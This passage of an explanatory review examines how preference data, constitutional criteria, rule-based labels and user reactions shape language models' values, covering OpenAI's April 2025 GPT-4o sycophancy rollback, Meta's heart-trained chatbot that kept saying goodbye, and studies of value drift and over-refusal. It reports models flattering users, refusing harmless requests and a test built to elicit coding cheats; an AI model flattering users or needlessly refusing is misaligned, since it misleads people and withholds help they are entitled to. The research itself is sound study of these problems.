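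The size of that range depends partly on how the candidate answers were generated. Repeated sampling gave too little variety, so the researchers asked for answers that argued one side strongly and the other only modestly. Weighting could then favor clearly partisan answers that ordinary sampling might never have produced.

The rise in harmfulness is easy to explain, because the test used prompts where people had judged the more helpful of two answers less safe. Less predictably, rewarding helpfulness made some conservative models more liberal, most clearly Gemma. In general, Qwen and GPT-OSS scored lower on instruction following than their untrained versions, while Gemma scored higher. These differences appeared across most settings, so they probably come from the fine-tuning as a whole rather than from any particular weight.

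### What a list of criteria cannot learn

Gaebler and colleagues also tested whether their reward would pick up a prejudice from its training labels. They took comparisons in which a model had recommended one of two jobs to a person, and reversed a growing share of those that went against gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models became more stereotyped, in film recommendations as well as job recommendations, while models trained with the weighted criteria hardly changed.

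The list of criteria helps explain this. One criterion measures how much a recommendation changes when the judge removes signs of a person's gender, but none records which gender benefits. The reward can therefore penalize unequal treatment but cannot directly favour stereotypes. However, the comparison was uneven because the ordinary reward models trained on 400 job comparisons containing the reversed labels, while the weighted criteria were fitted to 200 of these and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tests, which may have diluted the prejudice.

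The same limitation would affect legitimate preferences. If a group of raters cares about something that no criterion describes, the reward can reflect it only through criteria that happen to correlate with it. Anthropic's constitution and Claude's reading of it would then determine, before anyone voted, which disagreements the raters could express.

In another version, the researchers required every desirable behaviour to have a weight of at least zero and every undesirable one a weight of at most zero, except for the two political criteria. This resembles a veto, because the reward cannot directly favour sycophancy, whatever the rankings contain. It limits what the reward can learn from the labels as a whole but leaves the individual labels unchanged.

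### Rules that leave some pairs undecided

Lyu and Rahmani limit the judge model's role further. Llama-3.3-70B answers ten fixed questions about a request and a response, such as what the topic is, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules then turn its answers into a verdict. For example, the rules treat a refusal as unjustified if the topic is harmless, and as justified if the user asked for an explanation of a method on a sensitive topic. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one.

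They applied the method to 481 pairs and kept 465. It dropped 11 because both answers got the same verdict, and five because at least one answer fell under no rule. The rules don't cover which of two helpful answers is clearer or more accurate, so the method always drops such pairs.

The rules could miss many more cases than the five pairs. The ten questions allow 5,120 combinations of readings, and 476 of them match no rule. Of these, 384 concern topics the scheme treats as out of scope, such as gambling. The other 92 concern sensitive topics where the user asks for neither a method nor steps and mentions no educational, historical or fictional purpose, as in "Why do people join violent movements?" People might well disagree about how to answer such questions, and the filter removes them. They were rare here partly because the researchers started from prompts on which both the rules and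 a judge model could already rank a pair.

Fixed rules also remove disagreement from the pairs they keep. If 70 of 100 raters would choose A and 30 would choose B, the rules give every such pair the same label, which is equivalent to dropping all the B votes. Constitutional AI keeps some disagreement, because different principles can favour different answers and the judge's probabilities can fall between 0 and 1.

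### How the rules differed from a judge model

Lyu and Rahmani also had the same Llama model judge the answers directly, using plain descriptions of the rules. It rated 22 of the 465 pairs as ties. Of the other 443, its choice matched the rules on 350 and was the opposite on 93, or 21%.

They then trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO five times on each set of labels. The table shows how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, and how often it refused toxic requests.

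| Labels for the 443 pairs | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Judge model | 45.6% | 84.8% |
| Rules, with the request read again for each answer | 44.6% | 85.1% |
| Rules, with the request read once | 40.5% | 85.0% |

The last two rows use the same rules. In the earlier version, Llama read the request together with each answer, and in 291 of the 481 pairs it read the request differently for the two answers. Reading the request once and reusing the result accounts for about four of the five percentage points between the rules and the judge. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reading the request consistently rather than from having rules, although the instructions for reading it also changed between the two versions.

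The test detected refusals by matching set phrases near the start of an answer, so it doesn't show whether the additional answers were useful or safe. The pairs also came from those selected for the rules, so no model was trained on the judge's own choice of pairs.

### Can people contest what they can read?

The main argument for written principles is that people can read them and object. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts a constitution with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers, and Bai and colleagues make a similar point about tens of thousands of labels whose combined effect nobody can summarize. Lyu and Rahmani's records go further than a published list because someone who disputes a label can trace it to a reading of the request, to a rule or to the ranking of verdicts. For example, a critic who thinks partial help is better than a justified refusal knows which line to change.

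Much of the decision depends on how the judge model interprets each case. Two other language models read the requests with the same rules and ranking. GLM-4.5-Air kept 409 of the 465 labels, reversed 46 and left 10 undecided, while Mistral-Large kept 396, reversed 40 and left 29 undecided. Because the written rules were identical, a public debate about their wording would not have addressed these differences.

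Some of Llama's readings also erred in only one direction. Lyu and Rahmani compared its readings of 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. In 43 cases, Llama classified a prompt as a request for step-by-step instructions when the people did not, and it never made the opposite mistake. On a sensitive topic, the rules treat refusing such a request as justified and answering it substantively as harmful, so this error could teach a model to refuse people who only wanted an explanation.

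Llama produced no usable reading for eight of the 200 prompts because it offered support or declined the task. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the researchers had marked as harmful and about self-harm. A developer who dropped prompts without a usable reading would lose more than a third of that group, and readers could not tell this from the published rules.

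## Weighting the reactions of ordinary users: GPT-4o and Meta's Love reactions

Hired raters, judge models and constitutions are all substitutes for the judgment of a chatbot's users. Developers can also train on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a complaint in the next message. LMArena's voters are users too, but they visit the site to compare models, whereas most people who press a thumbs-up are using a chatbot for some other task.

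Developers usually weight such reactions and add them to other reward signals, such as those for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI did this in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days. Meta tried several weights in a live experiment and published the results.

### What happens when a developer adds a signal

The simplest way to combine signals is to take a weighted sum of their scores, as Gaebler and colleagues did with their constitutional criteria. Here, though, a single score can come from an entire reward model.

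Suppose a user asks whether a weak business plan is ready for investors. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the developer's main signal and 0.2 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The main signal has a weight of 1 throughout, and the last column assumes β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model.

| Weight of approval | Reward for frank answer | Reward for flattering answer | Ideal odds |
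|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 20 to 1 for frank |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 5 to 1 for frank |
| 0.43 | 1.09 | 1.09 | about even |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 3 to 1 for flattering |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 55 to 1 for flattering |

The main signal favours the frank answer by 0.3 in every row. Approval favours flattery by 0.7 times its weight, so flattery wins once that weight passes 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The main signal's influence on the result shrinks even though the developer never lowers its weight. If the developer instead makes the weights add up to 1, flattery wins once approval's weight passes 0.3.

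The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the signal it multiplies. If approval scores were ten times as large, a weight of 0.043 would produce the tie.

Two small changes can also make the flattering answer win together when neither would alone. An approval weight of 0.25 leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.125. Suppose another change to the training halves the frank answer's lead on the main signal, from 0.3 to 0.15. That change alone also leaves the frank answer ahead, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 0.025. A developer who tested each change separately would see the frank answer win both times.

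### OpenAI's update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained that it flattered them. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

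OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its updates on several reward signals, for things such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of users. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked good when tested separately, but that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users too much.

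This explanation fits the arithmetic, but outsiders can't verify it. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published no weights, no description of the primary signal and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler internal finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

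Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored, so the new signal, introduced in April, cannot be the only cause of the sycophancy. However, OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs data as a normal part of its training, so earlier models may have used it in some other form.

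### Why testing did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving small groups of users different versions of the model and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

These measures overlapped with the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so a model trained partly to win approval was likely to do well on them. The tests were reasonable evidence that people liked the model, but poor evidence that its answers were good for them. In the invented example, the flattering answer would win a test of approval alone by 0.9 to 0.2.

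OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, reported that according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

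### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good, and to try some models with volunteers first, but neither statement included a promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

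Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may not help much if a developer measures it by whether people come back. The flattering version had apparently done well on that measure too. Long-term signals are also harder to connect to a particular answer, since someone who returns next week may be reacting to dozens of answers.

Later documents only partly explain how OpenAI uses feedback. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" but did not explain how. It also said it still pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

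OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same week, is more specific about sycophancy. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, the rate of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

This remedy adds a signal that opposes flattery, whether or not the weight of approval changes. If approval has a weight of 1 in the invented example and the flattering answer scores 0.7 higher on sycophancy, a penalty with a weight above 0.57 would rank the frank answer first again. But such a penalty works only for faults that developers have thought to measure, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April.

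User reactions also continued to shape the product through the GPT-5 system's router, the component that decides which model answers a message. OpenAI trains the router on how often users prefer each model's responses and when they switch models. None of these documents gives the weight of user feedback in training the models themselves.

Commercial pressure to please users continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some users found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

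### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI's account leaves out numbers that are available for a similar experiment at Meta, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer and select a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of answers receive one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were most strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week.

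Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, counting every answer without one as a negative example. Answers with hearts were oversampled to make up 10% of the data, which gives each heart about 110 times the weight of a non-reaction. In principle, this multiplies every answer's predicted odds of a heart by the same factor, so the ranking of answers doesn't change.

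The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In all three, the weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while the weight for Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The first row of the table is calculated from the weights, and the other rows come from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

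| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness as a share of all weights | 70% | 64% | 54% |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is a rise from about 1,000 hearts per million answers to about 1,280. The smaller increase is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

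Han and colleagues consider a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance between Love and helpfulness. Helpfulness fell much less at 0.1 than at 0.3, but safety violations were already about an eighth more common at 0.1 and did not rise further at 0.3. The Love model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of its training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the safety signal instead.

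The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. The rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People who use the chatbot for company therefore had a large influence on its tone towards everyone, including someone who wants a tax rule explained and may never tap a heart, however good the answer. The Love model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

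### Why training on hearts produced goodbyes

People often give a Love reaction as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest Love weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, for example when a user typed gibberish. In another of the researchers' examples, the chatbot answered a greeting with a farewell.

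Preference pairs offer some protection against this kind of mistake because both answers come at the same point in a conversation. A Love reaction applies to a single answer, so there is no comparison to help the reward model distinguish between a user who liked the words and one who was just ending the conversation.

Han and colleagues tested whether labels on single answers could replace comparisons between pairs. From each helpfulness comparison in HH-RLHF, they kept one answer at random and recorded only whether it had won. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But the labels came from raters who had seen both answers, and every remaining answer had a label. The experiment therefore left out users' choice of when to react, which caused the goodbyes.

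The way Meta combined the signals may have contributed. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so an unhelpful goodbye to a prompt in the Love set could score highly without the helpfulness model directly penalizing it. The researchers suggest optimizing for Love reactions only when an answer also scores highly on helpfulness. Unlike adding the scores together, this would prevent a high Love score from outweighing low helpfulness.

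Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the GPT-4o update as too inclined to keep conversations going, while Meta's model had nearly the opposite problem because its training encouraged it to end them. The effect of training on "user approval" depends on which reaction a developer records and when people tend to give it.

### What users notice that judge models miss

Developers still have reasons to consider users' reactions despite these failures. Han and colleagues argue that hired raters follow developers' guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Users also know things that raters have to guess, such as whether an answer solved their problem.

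Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured the value of that knowledge in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and had language models revise the answer with or without seeing the objection. The larger model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without it. The smaller model resolved it in 53% of cases with the objection and 26% without it. Some of this gain comes from how the test was scored, since a revision counted as successful if it addressed the user's objection.

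More surprisingly, the judge model often failed to prefer the revision that solved the problem. The researchers selected the cases where only the revision that used the feedback had solved it, then asked the judge, a stronger model, which revision was better. It chose the correct one only 34% of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54% for the smaller one's, with ties counted as failures.

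It is difficult to decide whether a real complaint has been resolved, and human checks agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these conversations. Human checks agreed well with the verdicts on answers in which the researchers had planted errors, so that evidence is firmer. The judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. So a developer who lets a judge model decide which user feedback to trust may discard the feedback that contains the most new information.

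Don-Yehiya and colleagues used objections that users had written out. A thumbs-down gives a developer much less information, so their results support reading written complaints more than counting thumbs-down ratings.

### How noisy the reactions are

Users' praise seems to be a worse training signal than their complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections of chats and found that praise was rare and tended to follow slightly more toxic prompts. Some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and some used praise to encourage it to go further. Training a model to repeat the kinds of answers that users praised would therefore reward some harmful ones.

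Finding the feedback is also a problem. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly two thirds of the feedback that people had marked in a set of complete conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. When a reward model compared rewrites that used the complaint with answers written from scratch, it scored the rewrites higher only 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. This supports Don-Yehiya and colleagues' view that graders undervalue feedback they can't see, but even then the rewrites did no better than the answers written from scratch. Training on the rewrites improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

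Many complaints also apply only to the person who made them. Someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 48% of feedback that a judge model classified as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. This makes sense when training one model for everybody, since most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. But differences in values are most likely to appear in the feedback they discarded.

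### Who is left after filtering: WildReward

*WildReward* shows how much filtering a developer may need to turn ordinary chats into training data. The researchers started from WildChat-4.8M, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers used a judge model to sort follow-up messages from the collection into five levels of satisfaction and discarded those that remained neutral, which left 186,000 rated answers.

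The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model was competitive with larger ones trained on preference pairs. On the hardest part of a test that pits correct answers against more attractively written ones, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight other models. The opposite happened with hearts, probably because users' complaints often concern mistakes, while a heart often reflects a pleasant tone.

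The filters narrowed the range of people and subjects in several ways:

- They kept only conversations in English and Chinese.
- They removed requests that involved images, web searches, running code or a user's own document.
- They removed requests of fewer than five words and conversations with a history of more than 20 turns.

Each rule has a practical justification, but together they remove most of the world's languages, much office work and people who write tersely. The loss of long conversations matters particularly for sycophancy, because a reward model is then trained on short chats, which contain little evidence of how flattery affects someone over hours of conversation. A study by OpenAI and MIT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, found that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

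People who never comment on an answer are also left out of the data, unless the judge model rates the answer for them. Its instructions allowed it to do this when a user's message was unclear, and to record a good answer as a positive reaction. Some of the "user feedback" may therefore be the judge model's rating rather than the user's. In one test, the researchers also removed complaints that they thought reflected personal preference rather than a bad answer. These steps favour feedback about correctness over feedback about taste or values.

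The smallest correction, which covered about 572 cases or 0.3% of the final dataset, had the largest effect. In these cases, the judge model found that a user had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected the label. With the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model scored a refusal above a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without them. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should score the helpful answer higher, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. This drop suggests that developers who overrule users about refusals should measure how often the reward model favors needless refusals as well as how often it favors harmful answers.

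The researchers also compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other. The data from more users consistently produced better reward models. Developers who filter chats so have a practical reason, as well as fairness, to check how many people each rule removes and to limit how many examples come from any one person.

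## How far preference data move a model's values: the Value Drifts experiments

Choosing raters, reversing votes and weighting criteria can affect a model's values only if preference training can change those values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested this by tracking models' positions on abortion, immigration and nine other contested topics during training. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning usually sets these positions and that common preference datasets rarely change them, though some of their figures show larger changes than this suggests. They also built a preference dataset that could move a neutral model almost entirely to one side or the other, depending only on which answers they marked as chosen.

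### Measuring a position

The test questions came from PRISM. The researchers rewrote users' statements as questions, grouped them by subject and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, 550 in all. One question is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration".

The researchers saved copies of each model at regular points in training and had every copy answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives three shares that add up to 1, so a rise of 0.20 in support means roughly 20 more supportive answers in every hundred. GPT-4o's labels seem reliable, since two of the researchers agreed with them on 92% of a sample of 100 answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label on 93% of 25,000.

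The categories are less precise than the judge, GPT-4o. Bhatia and colleagues point out that opposing immigration for economic reasons counts the same as opposing it for cultural ones. The categories don't fit the topic of "family and relationship values" at all. GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer supported these values, and praise for traditional marriage arguably does, but the researchers' own training data treated such praise as opposition. When they trained one model towards "opposition" on this topic, its measured support rose by 0.18.

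### What supervised fine-tuning set

The researchers started from four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They fine-tuned each on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and separately on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers.

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on every topic. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the neutral share rose by 0.73 on abortion and 0.38 on immigration. Training on Alpaca had a smaller effect and mostly moved models towards support. It raised the same Llama model's support by 0.15 on both topics, but moved the larger Qwen model in no consistent direction. Most of the changes had happened by the first saved copy, about a tenth of the way through training.

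Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, whose answers often took no side. But GPT-3.5 had already been through preference training, so fine-tuning on its answers may pass on positions it learned from different raters' preference feedback.

Supervised fine-tuning also has the advantage of going first. It teaches a text predictor to answer questions, so any habit of answering that the model picks up counts as an effect of this stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) helps separate the effects of the stages. Its models usually train on balanced data until the last stage, so most reach it with no strong preference. The researchers also compare different orders of DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

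### How little is "little"?

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), DPO or SimPO (simple preference optimization). PPO is the usual algorithm for the older approach with a separate reward model. SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. It trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a set margin.

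The table shows how the neutral share changed during fine-tuning on WildChat and then during training on UltraFeedback. The researchers don't name the model behind the UltraFeedback figures, but the graphs beside them show the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so the figures are assumed to be for that model.

| Topic | Fine-tuning on WildChat | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
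| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as "minimal to no value drift". That description fits the abortion results but is hard to reconcile with the last row, where SimPO reversed nearly all of the increase in neutrality from fine-tuning. Support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and by 0.20 under PPO. By comparison, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised this Llama model's support by at most 0.23 on any topic, and the researchers count that as fine-tuning setting values. DPO also reduced neutrality on climate, but it raised opposition instead, by 0.10.

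Value Drifts reports similarly small changes with HH-RLHF. Its graphs for that dataset cover abortion, the topic on which the model's values had changed least under PPO and SimPO with UltraFeedback.

A plausible reason for the climate result is that UltraFeedback rewards helpfulness, and an answer that says an AI has no opinions isn't very helpful. Movva and colleagues found that this kind of reticence lost votes in PRISM. If training discourages it, the model may instead answer climate questions with the supportive answers it learned in pretraining. This could happen even if no pair in the dataset favoured climate action over inaction.

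### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a small value gap between the chosen and rejected answers. They searched the preference datasets for examples related to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify the position each answer took. The two groups of answers took similar positions, and the answers in a pair often differed only in style or tone, so the model could learn little from them about which position to take.

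Comparing the average chosen answer with the average rejected answer can hide large differences within pairs. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs about immigration. In 50 of them, the chosen answer supports immigration and the rejected one opposes it, and in the other 50 the positions are reversed. Chosen and rejected answers are then equally supportive on average, even though the two answers in every pair disagree.

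In this example, doubling the weight of the first 50 pairs would give the supporting position a two-to-one majority, which DPO would then exaggerate. Reweighting would have no effect if both answers in every pair took the same position. To find out which case applies, a developer has to count the pairs whose answers disagree on each topic.

### The same pairs with the labels reversed

To test their explanation, the researchers made a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics. For each, Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer that supported a position and another that opposed it. They trained models once with all the supportive answers marked as chosen and once with the labels swapped.

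The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the share of answers that took the position the labels favoured.

| Topic | Labels favour | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Opposition | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
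| Climate action | Opposition | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Opposition | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Opposition | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Before DPO, more than 85% of the model's answers on abortion were neutral. Afterward, at least 84% supported abortion or at least 90% opposed it, depending only on the preference labels. This is strong evidence that preference training can override the stance a model acquired in fine-tuning.

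Ordinary capability tests would barely have shown the change in values. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 71.3% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. It scored 70.4% after DPO towards support and 70.8% after DPO towards opposition, although its position on abortion had shifted by 0.85 and 0.62, respectively.

The pairs were designed to contrast one opinion with another, so the labels did not directly rate neutral answers. Yet the share of neutral answers on abortion fell sharply whichever side the labels favored. The model seems to have learned to take a side as well as which side to take.

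These results are probably near the upper end of what preference data can do, because every label on a topic favored the same stance and the models trained on nothing else. In practice, raters disagree and most pairs concern other subjects. Value Drifts did not test how many opinionated pairs it takes to move a model when they are mixed into ordinary data.

### Why the three methods differed

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies positions the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards positions it is unlikely to take. The smaller Qwen model fits this description. When the researchers trained it against climate action, its support fell by 0.37, but most of that shift went to neutral answers and opposition rose by only 0.08. The Llama model fits less well, since it moved further towards opposition than towards support on six of the 11 topics, including abortion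 and the death penalty.

Value Drifts explains the pattern by claiming that DPO pushes hardest when the chosen answer is already likely. But at the start of training, DPO's weighting factor is one half for every pair, however likely the answers are. Simple arithmetic may be a better explanation. If training multiplies a position's odds by 20, a 30% share rises to about 90%, while the same push raises a 2% share only to 29%.

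PPO barely moved the models trained on WildChat, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their results for models trained on Alpaca suggest that something else is involved, because PPO did move those models and the researchers list only one penalty setting for it. With labels favouring opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.54 on progressive economic policy, 0.50 on religion and 0.42 on climate action. It moved opposition further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. It's unclear which model these figures describe, because the researchers print identical ones for Llama and Qwen, presumably a copying error.

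A likelier explanation is that PPO learns only from answers the model writes during training. A model that is nearly always neutral seldom writes an answer against immigration, so the reward model rarely gets one to reward. A model trained on Alpaca takes sides more often, so it produces more answers that PPO can reinforce. DPO doesn't have this problem because the dataset supplies both the preferred and the rejected answer. PPO can therefore fail when the model's own answers vary too little, even if the answers in the preference data vary widely.

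SimPO's results are the hardest to interpret. It generally moved the model's values much less than DPO in this test, even though it has no reference model to limit the change. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that SimPO's margin was the reason, but changing it made little difference. They also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO and PPO. That could explain much of the gap, but not why SimPO shifted support for climate action further than DPO did on UltraFeedback. Until someone runs each method at several learning rates, the study is better evidence about these training setups than about the methods.

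Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference model and reduces drift. DPO's formula implies the reverse, and in their own account of PPO, a smaller β allows more drift. A developer who lowered β to protect a model's existing positions would probably cause more drift.

### Similar evidence from Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) reports similar evidence from much larger models. The researchers applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, then compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. Both groups scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, needless refusals and a programming task designed to elicit cheating.

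This was an informal update, and the researchers warn against applying it to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. The tests also concern safety rather than positions on immigration. Readers of Google DeepMind's post raised two further doubts, both reasonable. One asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, since the comparison includes no model without fine-tuning. Another suggested that Google's later safety training might be weak. Even if the later stages added little to Gemini's safety behaviour, stronger training at those stages might have added more.

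### Preferences that moved without matching pairs

Parikh (2026) found in *How Language Models Learn Taste* that a preference dataset with almost no brand names in it still changed a model's taste in brands, so a value gap isn't the only way for preference data to change a model. Language models usually say Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. In 26 of 42 categories, the brand that the 102 models recommended most often differed from the one they named most often.

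To find out where this comes from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. Each copy had to pick from a short list that included both brands. The table shows how the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one changed during DPO.

| Model | Change during DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
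| Tülu 3 8B | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

Supervised fine-tuning had barely changed these picks. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs for requests for brand advice, he found only three chosen answers and one rejected answer that led with the recommended brand. The effect wasn't limited to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO.

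Parikh suspects that the brand preferences come from the models that judged the training answers. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, and DPO moved Tülu's picks about 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This is modest support, because the interval runs from 2 to 14 points and Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test on the OLMo models found no clear effect.

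The shift also looks smaller in some of the models' generated answers. When OLMo 3 7B chose from its own lists of recommendations, DPO raised the probability of the recommended brand by 14 percentage points, but the share of generated answers that picked it rose by two, from 34% to 36%. That share reached 42% after reinforcement learning. For the other two models, probabilities and generated answers mostly agreed. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe.

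Sycophancy changed in a similar way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. In 125,000 of the training pairs, the chosen answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a tiny one. Nobody selected these pairs for their opinions, but training on them alone made the model more sycophantic than training on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

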